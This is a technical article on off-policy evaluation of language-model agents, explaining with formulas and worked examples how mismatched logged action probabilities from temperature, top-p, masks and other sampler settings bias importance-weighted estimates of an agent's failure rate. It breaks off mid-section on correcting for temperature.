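# When logged action probabilities do not match the language-model agent that acted

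## Action probabilities in agent logs and what they are for

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses each action by writing text, and other software carries the action out, for instance by searching a database, editing a file or sending an email. Companies that run such agents usually log what the agents did and what resulted. Off-policy evaluation uses a log of one decision-maker's actions to estimate how well a different decision-maker would do, without running the second one. Its standard tool is importance sampling, which re-weights the logged results to account for how likely each decision-maker was to produce them (Hanna, Niekum and Stone, 2018, *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*). The re-weighting requires the probability with which the agent chose each logged action. This probability is hard to get right for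 language-model agents, because several different quantities are called "probability" and many logs record the wrong one or none.

A *policy* is any rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The *logging policy* is the complete system that chose the logged actions: the model, its prompt, its sampling settings and the server it ran on. The *target policy* is the agent whose behaviour someone wants to estimate from another agent's log.

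### From token scores to a tool call

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a context (instructions, the conversation so far, earlier tool results), it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and a setting called temperature, $T$, stretches or squeezes the scores first:

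$$p_T(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T=1$ this is the plain softmax. Lower temperatures concentrate probability on the top token, and higher ones spread it out. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy customer-support agent in which the same scores give the token for looking up an order a probability of 0.869 at $T=0.5$, 0.637 at $T=1$ and 0.453 at $T=2$.

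Top-p sampling then cuts off the tail. It ranks the tokens from most to least probable, keeps the smallest leading group $N_p$ whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, and rescales what is left:

$$\tilde p(i) = \frac{p_T(i)}{\sum_{j \in N_p} p_T(j)} \ \text{ for } i \in N_p, \qquad \tilde p(i) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

The software uses a pseudo-random number to pick one token from the resulting distribution and appends it to the context. The model then scores the vocabulary again. The *decoding settings* are all the settings that determine how the software gets from the scores to the drawn token. They are temperature, top-p, top-k (which keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring tokens), penalties on repeated tokens, masks that forbid some tokens, and the seed that starts the random-number generator.

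Once the model has finished generating tokens, a parser turns them into an action, typically a tool call with some arguments. The tool returns an observation, which is added to the context, and the next round begins. The whole sequence of observations and actions is a *trajectory*. Hydari and Iqbal stress that sampling one different token can change the tool call and, as a result, everything that follows.

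Suppose a file-handling agent has three tools: read, write and delete. At one point in its task, the model gives read probability 0.6, write 0.3 and delete 0.1. For now, assume that each tool call is a single token and that the agent samples from the full distribution at temperature 1, so it chooses the calls at those rates. A new version of the agent, the target policy, would choose read with probability 0.5, write with 0.3 and delete with 0.2. Only delete does harm here, so the new agent's true failure rate is 0.2. Somebody who already knew which calls do harm could calculate this rate without any data. In practice, the log is useful because the harm shows up only in the logged outcomes.

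### Why use an old agent's log at all

Measuring a new agent's failure rate by running it costs money and may have irreversible side effects, as Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*. This objection is strong for safety estimates, because running the agent could cause the very failures that people want to prevent. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, make the same case for audits before deployment, where the available records often come from an older version of the system or from human operators. Another motive for using existing records is the expense of judging outcomes. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, start from the fact that human ratings accumulate for earlier models, while the model to be evaluated is newer.

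For chat, Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, recommend drawing fresh responses from the new model rather than relying on logged ones, because generating text is cheap and only grading is expensive. This advice works fairly well for a single tool call, since a grader can judge the new agent's next call without executing it, but poorly for trajectories. The second action in a trajectory depends on what the first one did to the files, and learning that requires a live run or an accurate simulator.

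### Importance weighting for one action

Write $h$ for the history up to the decision, $a$ for the action, and $Y$ for the outcome, with $Y=1$ for a failure and $Y=0$ otherwise. Let $\mu(a \mid h)$ be the logging policy's probability of the action and $\pi(a \mid h)$ the target policy's. The target's failure rate at this decision is

$$V = \sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\, E[Y \mid h, a]$$

The log does not contain draws from $\pi$, but multiplying and dividing by $\mu$ turns the sum into an average over draws from $\mu$:

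$$V = \sum_a \mu(a \mid h)\, \frac{\pi(a \mid h)}{\mu(a \mid h)}\, E[Y \mid h, a] = E_\mu[\,wY\,], \qquad w = \frac{\pi(a \mid h)}{\mu(a \mid h)}$$

The ratio $w$ is the *importance weight*. The estimate is the average of $w_i Y_i$ over the $n$ logged records. A log of 1,000 decisions in the running example would, on average, look like this:

| Tool call | Logging policy | Target policy | Weight | Records | Harmful |
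|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| read | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 600 | no |
| write | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 300 | no |
| delete | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 100 | yes |

Counting failures without weights gives 100 in 1,000, or 0.1, which is the old agent's failure rate. With weights, each deletion counts double, so the sum is 200 and the estimate is 0.2, the correct value.

The derivation requires two conditions. First, $\mu$ must be the probability with which the logging policy actually drew the action. A wrong value in the denominator generally shifts the estimate, and collecting more records does not fix it. Second, the logging policy's *support*, the set of actions to which it gives a probability above zero, must include every action the target policy might take. Where it does not, as Li and colleagues note, the missing part cannot be identified from the log without further assumptions, and more trajectories from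 the same policy do not help. Suppose the old agent had run with top-p at 0.85. Read and write together already reach 0.9, so the sampler would always have discarded delete. The log would contain no deletions and the weighted failure rate would be zero, even though the new agent deletes in one case out of five.

### Trajectories and the effective sample size

For a whole trajectory the same trick applies to the probability of everything that happened. Under the target policy, that probability is

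$$P_\pi(\tau) = p(o_0) \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\, P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

where $o_0$ is the first observation and the last factor describes how the environment responds. Under the logging policy the formula is the same with $\mu$ in place of $\pi$. If both agents face the same environment, its terms cancel in the ratio, and what remains is a product of one-step weights:

$$w(\tau) = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

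The method therefore needs no model of how files, websites or users react, which is its main advantage. Its drawback is that the ratios multiply. If a trajectory consisted of ten choices like the one in the running example, its weight could be anywhere from 0.16 (ten reads) to 1,024 (ten deletions).

The usual gauge of this damage is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted records that would carry as much information as the weighted log:

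$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

When all weights are equal, $n_{\text{eff}} = n$. When one record has nearly all the weight, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is close to 1. It is about 895 for the 1,000 single decisions above, roughly 330 for 1,000 trajectories of ten such choices, and about 4 for 1,000 trajectories of fifty.

Liu and colleagues tested real agents on four benchmarks, including a simulated web shop and a household text game. When they replaced half of the target agent's actions with random admissible ones, the importance ratios spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. The estimate from the variant of importance sampling that divides by the sum of the weights depended on a single trajectory, and on the household game its ranking of target policies was uncorrelated with the true ranking. These failures occurred even though the experimenters had supplied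 the logging model's token probabilities, which real evaluators often lack.

A low effective sample size is therefore a reliable warning, but a high one is less reassuring than it seems, because the formula uses only the weights and does not account for where the failures occur. In the running example, all failures fall on the records with the largest weight. The estimate has a variance of 0.36 per record, against 0.16 for live runs of the new agent, so the log is worth about 444 live runs, half the effective sample size of 895. Landesberg and Narayan smoothed the weights and raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the log to over 80%, but the method still ordered pairs of models correctly only 47% of the time, which is about chance. They attribute this to poor coverage. For the models that differed meaningfully from the logging model, only 19% to 49% of the logged responses lay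 in the region where the new model's own responses concentrate. Their data were free-form chat responses, and they allow that the method may still be workable for choices among tools.

### Four different probabilities

The symbol $\mu(a \mid h)$ hides a practical question, namely which number to put there.

The *model probability* is the softmax of the model's unmodified scores, at temperature 1 and without truncation. The *sampling probability*, or propensity, is the probability with which the token or action was drawn, after all decoding settings were applied. The *reported probability* is whatever number the server returned and the log stored. A *rescored probability* is computed later by running a model over the logged text and reading off the probability of each token given the ones before it, a procedure known as teacher forcing.

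Importance weighting needs the sampling probability. The model probability equals it when the agent sampled at temperature 1 with no truncation, penalties or masks, as in the running example so far. At temperature 0.5, the model probability of delete is still 0.1, but the agent draws it with probability 0.02. With greedy decoding, which always takes the top token, read has a sampling probability of 1 and the other two calls have 0, regardless of their model probabilities. The reported probability may match either quantity, depending on the server's conventions.

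Rescoring recovers the sampling probability only if the evaluator uses the same model weights, numerical precision and serving software as the logging policy, feeds in exactly the same context and tokens, and applies the same decoding settings to the scores. Even then, the arithmetic has to come out the same. Landesberg and Narayan tested this by rescoring responses for a clone of the logging policy. Every importance weight should have been 1 and the effective sample size 100% of the log, but they got 26%. There was no difference in behaviour to correct for, so most of the apparent disagreement between the policies came from the measurement.

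The numerator must also be a sampling probability, in this case the target policy's, computed under the decoding settings the new agent will use. If that agent will run at temperature 0.5, a plain softmax from the new model gives the wrong probabilities. The numerator is usually easier for the evaluator to get right than the denominator, because the new agent is available and its settings are known.

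### When many strings make the same tool call

Real tool calls are strings of tokens, and the parser maps many strings to one call. `{"tool":"delete"}` and `{"tool": "delete"}` differ by a space and delete the same file. The probability of the *action* is then a sum. In the notation of Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, slightly simplified, with $N$ for the map that normalises a string $s$ to an action and $q$ for the token probabilities after masking:

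$$\pi(a \mid h) = \sum_{s:\,N(s)=a}\ \prod_k q(s_k \mid h, s_{<k})$$

The weight can use either the probability of the logged string or the sum over all strings for the same action. Suppose the old agent writes the compact form of delete with probability 0.09 and the spaced form with 0.01, while the new agent writes them with probabilities 0.02 and 0.18. The action probabilities are still 0.1 and 0.2, so the action-level weight is still 2. The string-level weights are 0.22 for the compact form and 18 for the spaced one. Both methods give the same answer on average, since 0.09 × 0.22 + 0.01 × 18 = 0.2. But because the agents differ in spacing, the string-level estimate from 1,000 records depends heavily on about ten spaced deletions. Its standard error is 0.057, compared with 0.019 for the action-level estimate, and the effective sample size drops from 895 to about 250.

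This holds in general because the action-level weight is the average of the string-level weights over the strings that the logging policy uses for that action, and averaging cannot increase variance. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) contains a similar theorem for sums over the states an agent passes through. Summing over strings also relaxes the support condition, because the old agent need only have made the same call, however it was written.

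Mixing string and action probabilities, however, is wrong. If the log stores the probability of the string and the evaluator divides the new agent's action probability by it, the weights become 2.2 and 20. The estimate is then 0.4, twice the true value, because this counts the action once for every spelling the old agent uses.

String probabilities suffice when both halves of the ratio refer to the same string and the two agents spell their calls alike. They are also exact action probabilities when a grammar permits only one way to write each call. Otherwise the sum is better, but it is rarely computable in full. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^94 strings of length twenty. Fujikawa and colleagues define the sum but, in their main comparison, score only the standard tokenisation of each action. They also tested a mask that restricts the model to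 well-formed actions, and found that it changed the average log-probability of an action by −0.01 to +0.03 nats (units of the natural logarithm), or at most about 3% in probability. This suggests that malformed strings matter little, but the test does not cover alternative spellings that the grammar permits. Small shifts can also accumulate. A steady shift of 0.03 nats per step over 24 steps, the average trajectory length in that comparison, would about double a trajectory's probability.

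The alternative is to estimate an action's probability by sampling. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), a study of how models choose between two courses of action, draws many strings from the model, maps each to an action, and counts the results. For the delete action, which has probability 0.1, a hundred draws give a standard error of 0.03, or 30% of the value. The rare actions that matter most for safety need far more draws. Sampling also requires that the old agent still be available. A third way is to define actions coarsely. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) weights each turn by the choice of tool and style and ignores the wording. It uses propensities from a model fitted to the log and caps the ratios at 50. The paper does not claim that its value estimates are unbiased for long conversations.

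Summing the probabilities of all the strings that express an action is valid only if the wording has no later effect. In most agents, the string goes back into the context, where it can influence the next choice. Fujikawa and colleagues avoid this by rewriting logged actions into a common form before any agent reads them. An agent that keeps its own wording in context needs string-level weights, because the alternative is a sum over whole histories that nobody can compute.

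The problem is worse for agents that reason in text before acting, because the string then includes perhaps thousands of tokens of reasoning. Keeping the logged reasoning fixed and comparing only the probabilities of the tool call that follows it gives less extreme weights. However, those weights estimate the failure rate of a hybrid agent that reasons like the old agent and chooses tool calls like the new one.

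## How a wrong probability changes a safety estimate

Suppose the logging policy drew its actions with probabilities $\mu(a)$ but the log stores different numbers, $\hat\mu(a)$. An evaluator who relies on the log computes the weight $\hat w = \pi/\hat\mu$ where the correct weight is $\pi/\mu$. The agent still drew its actions at the rates $\mu$, so as the log grows, the average of $\hat w Y$ settles at

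$$A = \sum_a \mu(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{\hat\mu(a)}\,\ell(a) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\frac{\mu(a)}{\hat\mu(a)}\,\ell(a)$$

where $\ell(a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to a failure (the history $h$ is left out to keep the formula short). The true failure rate $V$ is the same sum without the ratio $\mu/\hat\mu$. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, derive the bias in this form for choices among a finite set of actions. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, derive its counterpart for film ratings that users chose whether to give.

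Actions that never cause a failure drop out of the sum, however wrong their logged probabilities are. The ratio $A/V$ is the average of $\mu/\hat\mu$ over the failures the new agent would have. The estimated failure rate can therefore be wrong by a factor of five even when 99% of the log's records are accurate, if the other 1% are the failures.

### The running example with the wrong numbers

Suppose the log of the file-handling agent contains the familiar probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the agent actually drew read, write and delete with probabilities 0.783, 0.196 and 0.022. An unrecorded temperature of 0.5 would produce this gap. A thousand decisions would look roughly like this:

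| Tool call | Recorded probability | Actual probability | Records | Weight used | Correct weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| read | 0.6 | 0.783 | 783 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| write | 0.3 | 0.196 | 196 | 1 | 1.53 |
| delete | 0.1 | 0.022 | 22 | 2 | 9.2 |

Each deletion should count 9.2 times but counts only twice, so the estimated failure rate is about 0.043 when the true rate is 0.2. If the log had instead recorded 0.022 for an agent that deleted with probability 0.1, the estimate would have been 0.92. Overstating the logged probability of a harmful action makes the new agent look safer than it is, and understating it has the opposite effect.

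Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of records gives the *self-normalised* estimate, which usually has a lower variance at the price of a small bias, as Schnabel and colleagues note. With wrong probabilities it settles at

$$A_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_a \pi(a)\,\frac{\mu(a)}{\hat\mu(a)}\,\ell(a)}{\sum_a \pi(a)\,\frac{\mu(a)}{\hat\mu(a)}}$$

In the example the average weight is 0.89, so dividing by it raises the estimate from 0.043 to about 0.049. Self-normalising removes an error that multiplies every weight by the same factor. Here the error is a factor of 4.6 on deletions and runs in the opposite direction on reads, so the average weight stays close to 1 and dividing by it corrects little. The division also lets errors on harmless calls affect the result, although they have no effect on the plain estimate.

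### Why the confidence interval does not cover the error

With 1,000 records, the plain estimate has a standard error of 0.009 and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.025 to 0.062. An evaluator might then issue a safety certificate, a claim with stated confidence that the agent's failure rate is below a limit, here 0.1. But the agent's true failure rate is twice that limit. With 100,000 records, the interval narrows to between 0.042 and 0.045, which makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong estimate.

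A confidence interval describes how much an estimate would vary across logs of the same size collected in the same way. Those logs would all contain the same wrong probabilities, so the interval doesn't account for the error they cause. Bootstrapping, which resamples the existing records, has the same limitation. Landesberg and Narayan observed a similar failure with another kind of systematic error. They computed 95% intervals from an automated judge's uncorrected scores, and the intervals never contained the true value in 50 repetitions.

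The wrong weights also make the interval too narrow. With the correct weights, the standard error would be 0.042, more than four times as large, because 22 deletions would carry large weights. For the same reason, the wrong weights inflate the effective sample size to about 962 out of 1,000, compared with 382 under the correct weights.

In *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, Li (2026) found a stronger version of this effect in a benchmark with two actions. Li simulated the logging policy, so the exact probabilities were available, and then replaced them with estimates from the logged data. The share of test settings in which the weighted estimate was more than 10% off rose from 6.3% to between 37% and 63%, depending on the estimation method. With exact probabilities, a low effective sample size predicted these failures well, scoring 0.85 on a scale where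 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a single overall action rate replaced the individual probabilities, the score fell to 0.05, so the settings that looked safest were usually the worst. A constant probability hides the spread of the weights, so the effective sample size mostly reflects the share of records on which the two policies agreed. In Li's data, that share was highest where the true probabilities were most extreme.

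Li's logging policy was hard to reconstruct, according to the paper, so the 37–63% figure should not be taken as a prediction for agent logs. The result is still a good reason not to treat an adequate effective sample size as evidence that the recorded probabilities are right.

### Small token errors multiply

Because the probability of a tool call is a product over its tokens, the token errors add up on the log scale. Let $\varepsilon_k$ be the log of the actual probability of token $k$ minus the log of the recorded one. Over $L$ tokens the weight is then wrong by the factor

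$$\frac{\hat w}{w} = \exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{L} \varepsilon_k\right)$$

Take the simplest random case, in which the $\varepsilon_k$ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. Their sum is normal with variance $Ls^2$, so the weights carry a lognormal error. For an error factor $e^{E}$ with $E \sim N(0, Ls^2)$, the effective share of the sample is

$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n} \approx \frac{\left(E[e^{E}]\right)^2}{E[e^{2E}]} = \frac{e^{Ls^2}}{e^{2Ls^2}} = e^{-Ls^2}$$

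This is the share for two identical agents, whose weights should all be 1. If the agents differ and the errors are unrelated to the true weights, the evaluator has to multiply this share by the share the true weights would give.

| Error per token ($s$) | 50 tokens | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |
| 0.05 | 88% | 29% | 0.0004% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 0.7% | practically zero |

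A per-token error of 0.05 in log probability, about 5% in probability, has little effect on the estimate for a short tool call but cuts the effective sample size to 29% at 500 tokens. Landesberg and Narayan measured 26% when they rescored responses for a clone of the logging policy. For a 500-token response, that would correspond to an error of about 0.052 per token.

A constant error accumulates faster than independent errors do. If every recorded log-probability is too low by 0.001, meaning each probability is about 0.1% too low, then over 5,000 tokens the errors add up to 5 and the weight is too large by a factor of $e^5 \approx 148$. If the errors were instead independent, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.001, their sum would have a standard deviation of only about 0.07, because it grows with the square root of the length.

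The normal model simplifies how real errors behave. Real errors are often not independent, because they share a cause such as a wrong setting. Their size also depends on how certain the model was. When a token's logged and true probabilities are both close to 1, their logarithms can hardly differ. Very large errors may also be much more common than under a normal distribution. A single token whose probability is off by a factor of ten shifts the sum by 2.3, about twice the sum's standard deviation for 500 tokens with $s = 0.05$. The table is therefore better as a guide to how the damage grows with length than as a prediction for a particular server.

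### How far the errors cancel

The error in a safety estimate may be smaller than these calculations suggest. Token errors can be positive or negative, so some cancel. The same errors often affect both the numerator and the denominator, which can limit their effect on the ratio, and averaging over thousands of records can reduce some of the error that remains.

Positive and negative errors largely cancel. If 500 log-probability errors of 0.05 all had the same sign, the weight would be wrong by a factor of about 70 billion. If their signs are independent, a one-standard-deviation error changes the weight by a factor of 3, which is still large for a failure rate.

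Averaging over records does not fully cancel these errors, because they cancel on the log scale but the estimate averages the weights themselves. A weight that is three times too large adds more than a weight that is three times too small takes away. For 500 tokens with $s = 0.05$, the average error factor is $e^{Ls^2/2} \approx 1.87$, so the plain estimate is about 87% too high even though the token errors average zero. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) makes the general point that unbiased estimates of the probabilities can still give a biased result, because the weights are ratios. For example, if the log recorded the probability of delete as 0.05 in half of the cases and 0.15 in the other half, the average would be the correct 0.1, but the estimated failure rate would be 0.27 instead of 0.2.

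If the logged probabilities sum to 1 over the possible actions, the average of $\ln(\mu/\hat\mu)$ over the actions the agent drew is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and logged distributions, which is positive whenever they differ. In other words, the agent most often draws actions whose probability the log understates. In the running example, the average is 0.091 per decision. Over fifty decisions, a typical trajectory gets a weight about 95 times too large, while each deletion lowers the weight by a factor of 4.6. If at least one deletion in ten decisions counts as a failure, the new agent's true failure rate is 0.89, but the faulty log gives a plain estimate of 0.12 and a self-normalised estimate of 0.39.

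Self-normalising corrects for an average shift in the weights if all trajectories are equally long and the shift is unrelated to the outcome. But agents' trajectories vary in length, and a constant error of 0.001 per token inflates the weight of a 6,000-token trajectory by a factor of 2.7 relative to a 5,000-token one. If failed runs tend to be longer, because the agent retries or gets lost, the error biases the estimated failure rate.

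The strongest part of the objection is that errors in the numerator and denominator can cancel. Suppose the evaluator computes both probabilities with the same software, each with a per-token error of standard deviation $s$, and the two errors have correlation $r$. Their difference has variance $2s^2(1-r)$, so the effective share over $L$ tokens becomes $e^{-2Ls^2(1-r)}$. With $s = 0.05$ and 500 tokens, this is 78% for a correlation of 0.9, but only 8% for uncorrelated errors. The numerator's error raises the effective share only if the correlation is above one half.

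Errors from wrong settings do not cancel in this way. Suppose the new agent also runs at the unrecorded temperature, which changes its probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. Its true failure rate is then 0.105, but an evaluator who uses the unadjusted probabilities for both agents still estimates 0.043.

In the most encouraging experiment, Schnabel and colleagues estimated the probabilities of film ratings being present from smaller and smaller samples, which made the estimates worse, and compared the weighted results with an unweighted average. Weighting never did worse. For one error measure, the estimated probabilities beat the true ones. They attribute this known effect partly to a resemblance to stratification. Estimated probabilities adapt to how often each kind of record happens to occur in the sample, which removes some of the chance variation. Wrong decoding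 settings stored in a log have no such connection to the observed frequencies. In the running example, where the true rate is 0.2, wrong weighting gives 0.043 and no weighting gives 0.022, so weighting is closer but neither estimate is useful. With the opposite mix-up, wrong weighting gives 0.92 and no weighting gives 0.1, so the finding that weighting never does worse does not hold in general.

### What a bound on the error buys

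An evaluator who can limit the error without knowing it exactly can still say something about the true failure rate. For a trajectory $\tau$, let

$$E(\tau) = \sum_t \ln \frac{\mu(a_t \mid h_t)}{\hat\mu(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

be the total log error, and suppose that $|E(\tau)| \le \Gamma$ for every failing trajectory the new agent could produce. The bias identity for trajectories is

$$A = \sum_\tau P_\pi(\tau)\, e^{E(\tau)}\, Y(\tau)$$

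Every factor $e^{E(\tau)}$ lies between $e^{-\Gamma}$ and $e^{\Gamma}$, and no term is negative, so $A$ lies between $e^{-\Gamma}V$ and $e^{\Gamma}V$. Turning this around gives

$$e^{-\Gamma} A \;\le\; V \;\le\; \min\left(1,\; e^{\Gamma} A\right)$$

In the running example, the largest log error is $\ln 4.6 \approx 1.53$, for the delete call. The interval runs from 0.009 to 0.2, and the true rate is at its upper end because all the failures come from the call with the largest error.

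The unnormalised estimate approaches $A$ as the log grows. With a finite log, the evaluator computes an upper confidence limit for $A$ and multiplies it by $e^\Gamma$. The guarantee for the self-normalised estimate is looser. It applies to the odds of failure, $V/(1-V)$, and its factor is $e^{2\Gamma}$ if the error bound holds for all trajectories, because errors can inflate the weights of successes while shrinking those of failures.

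The bound also requires support. If the sampler had discarded delete altogether, the log error would be infinite and no finite $\Gamma$ would exist.

Even with full support, the interval quickly becomes too wide to be useful as trajectories get longer. If each token's log error is at most $\epsilon$, the safe choice for a trajectory of $L$ tokens is $\Gamma = \epsilon L$. Suppose the upper limit for $A$ is 0.1% and the evaluator wants to certify a failure rate below 1%. Then $e^\Gamma$ must be below 10, so $\Gamma$ must be below 2.3. This allows about 2,300 tokens at an error of 0.001 per token, 230 at 0.01, and 46 at 0.05. For a 5,000-token trajectory with an error bound of 0.001, the upper limit rises from 0.1% to 15%, and any $A$ above 0.7% gives an upper limit of 100%. Assuming independent errors would give a much tighter result, but the certificate would then depend on an assumption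 that fails when errors share a cause, such as a wrong temperature.

### Doubly robust estimates

Another approach adds a second source of information. An *outcome model* $\hat\ell(h,a)$ predicts how likely each action is to cause a failure. An evaluator can average these predictions over the new agent's choices without any weights, which is called the direct method. A *doubly robust* estimate starts from the direct method and uses the weights only to correct its prediction errors:

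$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid h_i)\,\hat\ell(h_i,a) + \hat w_i\left(Y_i - \hat\ell(h_i,a_i)\right)\right]$$

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, showed that the bias of this estimate is an average of the product of two errors. In the notation used so far, it is

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\left(1 - \frac{\mu(a)}{\hat\mu(a)}\right)\left(\hat\ell(a) - \ell(a)\right)$$

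If either the probabilities or the outcome model are correct, the product is zero and so is the bias. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (2024) states the same either-or condition for human judgments of logged responses. When both are wrong, the result depends on where they are wrong. With the faulty log of the running example, different outcome models give:

| Predicted risk of read, write, delete | Direct method | Doubly robust |
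|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 (correct) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0, 0, 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.169 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.054 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.043 |

Even with the wrong weights, the estimate is close to correct if the outcome model is nearly right about deletions. But if the model assigns every call the same risk, the correction makes the estimate worse. The correction would have added 0.1 to the direct estimate with the proper weights, but it subtracts 0.046 because the many harmless reads outweigh the deletions under the wrong ones.

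The error bound that Dudík and colleagues derive for the doubly robust estimate has one part that shrinks as the number of records grows and another that does not. The second part is the largest relative error of the probabilities multiplied by the average absolute error of the outcome model. If these errors are 0.5 and 0.02, the bias could be as large as 0.01, which is the entire margin of a certificate for a 1% failure rate.

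The doubly robust estimate worked well in Li's benchmark, where conditions were favourable. There were only two actions, a floor on the probabilities kept every weight below 50, and the outcome model was reasonably good. When estimated probabilities replaced the exact ones, the estimate's typical error relative to the true value went from 0.037 to between 0.036 and 0.042, while the error of plain weighting grew by a factor of 1.9 to 4.9. On one simulated dataset, a cruder outcome model raised the doubly robust error from 0.037 to 0.049.

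Doubly robust estimation is harder for trajectories. *Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy* (Lee and Paik, 2024) uses a version for sequences of decisions, in which the correction at each step is multiplied by all the weights up to that step. Errors in the weights therefore compound again unless the outcome model is accurate. The outcome model is also harder to get right, because it must predict from each intermediate state whether the new agent will eventually fail. The method estimates the logging policy too, and it converges to the right answer if either the logging-policy model or the outcome model is correctly specified, but it still requires full support.

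For free-form text, the correction may contribute very little. Xiang and colleagues note that when two language models differ substantially, nearly all the weights in a finite sample are close to zero, so the estimate relies mostly on the outcome model. In Landesberg and Narayan's comparison of chat models, doubly robust estimates ranked 94.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 94.4% for the direct method on fresh responses.

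Safety estimates are harder still because both models tend to be weakest on the same actions. An outcome model learns the risk of deleting a file from logged deletions, but only 22 of the faulty log's 1,000 records are deletions, and their weights are wrong by a factor of 4.6. This does no harm in the running example, because every deletion is a failure and a few cases are enough to learn that. If only one deletion in fifty destroyed something important, the log would probably contain no such failure for the outcome model to learn from.

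## Temperature, top-p and what the server reports

The faulty log in the last section recorded a probability of 0.1 for deletions that the agent made with probability 0.022. A server with no software bug will produce the same log if it samples tokens at temperature 0.5 but returns the model's probabilities from before temperature is applied.

### The sampler's steps in order

Serving software changes the model's scores several times before it draws a token. vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, does so in this order:

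| Step | What it does | Can it rule a token out? |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed tokens, forbidden words | Sets the scores of excluded tokens to minus infinity | yes |
| Minimum length, logit bias | Holds back the end of the text; adds a chosen number to the scores of chosen tokens | in effect, with a very large negative bias |
| Penalties | Lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared | no |
| Temperature | Divides every score by $T$ | only at zero |
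| Min-p | Drops tokens below a set fraction of the top token's probability | yes |
| Top-k, top-p | Keep only the leading tokens | yes |
| Draw | Rescales what is left and picks a token | no |

By default, vLLM computes the reported probabilities before applying any of these steps. Each row of the table is therefore a possible reason for the reported probability to differ from the sampling probability.

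Logit bias is the easiest step to follow. In a short derivation on a personal website, kinianlo gives the effect of adding $\Delta_i$ to the score of token $i$:

$$p'_i = \frac{p_i\, e^{\Delta_i}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{\Delta_j}}$$

Suppose the operator of the file-handling agent lowers the score of delete by 2 as a crude precaution. The probability of delete falls from 0.1 to 0.015. If the log still contains 0.1, each deletion gets a weight of 2 instead of 13.5, and the new agent's estimated failure rate is 0.03 instead of the true 0.2.

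Penalties work like a bias that depends on the text so far. A frequency penalty of 0.5 lowers a token's score by 0.5 for each time it has occurred. After three reads, the score of read has fallen by 1.5, and the probabilities of read, write and delete become 0.25, 0.56 and 0.19. A penalty intended to reduce repetition has therefore also nearly doubled the probability of a deletion.

Whether the penalty counts those three reads depends on the server, because an agent's earlier calls are part of the prompt for its next request. TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's software for running language models, has a setting for how many prompt tokens the presence and frequency penalties ignore. The default is zero, according to its *SamplingParams* page, so the penalties count the whole prompt unless someone changes the setting. An evaluator therefore needs to know the size of the penalty and which text it covered.

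Masks for structured output force the model to write a well-formed tool call. Suppose that in a risky situation the model gives probability 0.5 to asking the user a question in plain text, and 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 to read, write and delete. A mask that permits only tool calls removes the question and rescales the other probabilities to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the log recorded the unmasked probability of 0.05 for delete, the estimated failure rate would be 0.4, twice the true value. Fujikawa and colleagues measured a small average effect for their mask, but the error can still be this large at a particular decision because it depends on how much probability the mask removes there.

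It is also unclear whether the reported probability is computed before or after such a mask. The vLLM sampler applies its list of allowed tokens after taking the raw values, but its code has no step for a grammar, so vLLM must apply grammar masks somewhere else. If that happens before the sampler receives the scores, even the "raw" probabilities reflect the mask. An evaluator can check by requesting the most likely alternatives at a masked position and looking for forbidden tokens among them.

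No fixed list can cover every possible step. vLLM's own summary of its steps omits an adjustment that the code makes for a limit on reasoning tokens. NVIDIA's *Sampling* page shows users how to insert their own function, and the example function squares every score. A log that stored only temperature, top-p and the penalties would not show that this function had been applied.

### Correcting for a known temperature

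Since a token's model probability $p_i$ is proportional to $e^{z_i}$, the tempered quantity $e^{z_i/T}$ is proportional to $p_i^{1/T}$. Temperature therefore acts on the probabilities directly:

$$p_T(i) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

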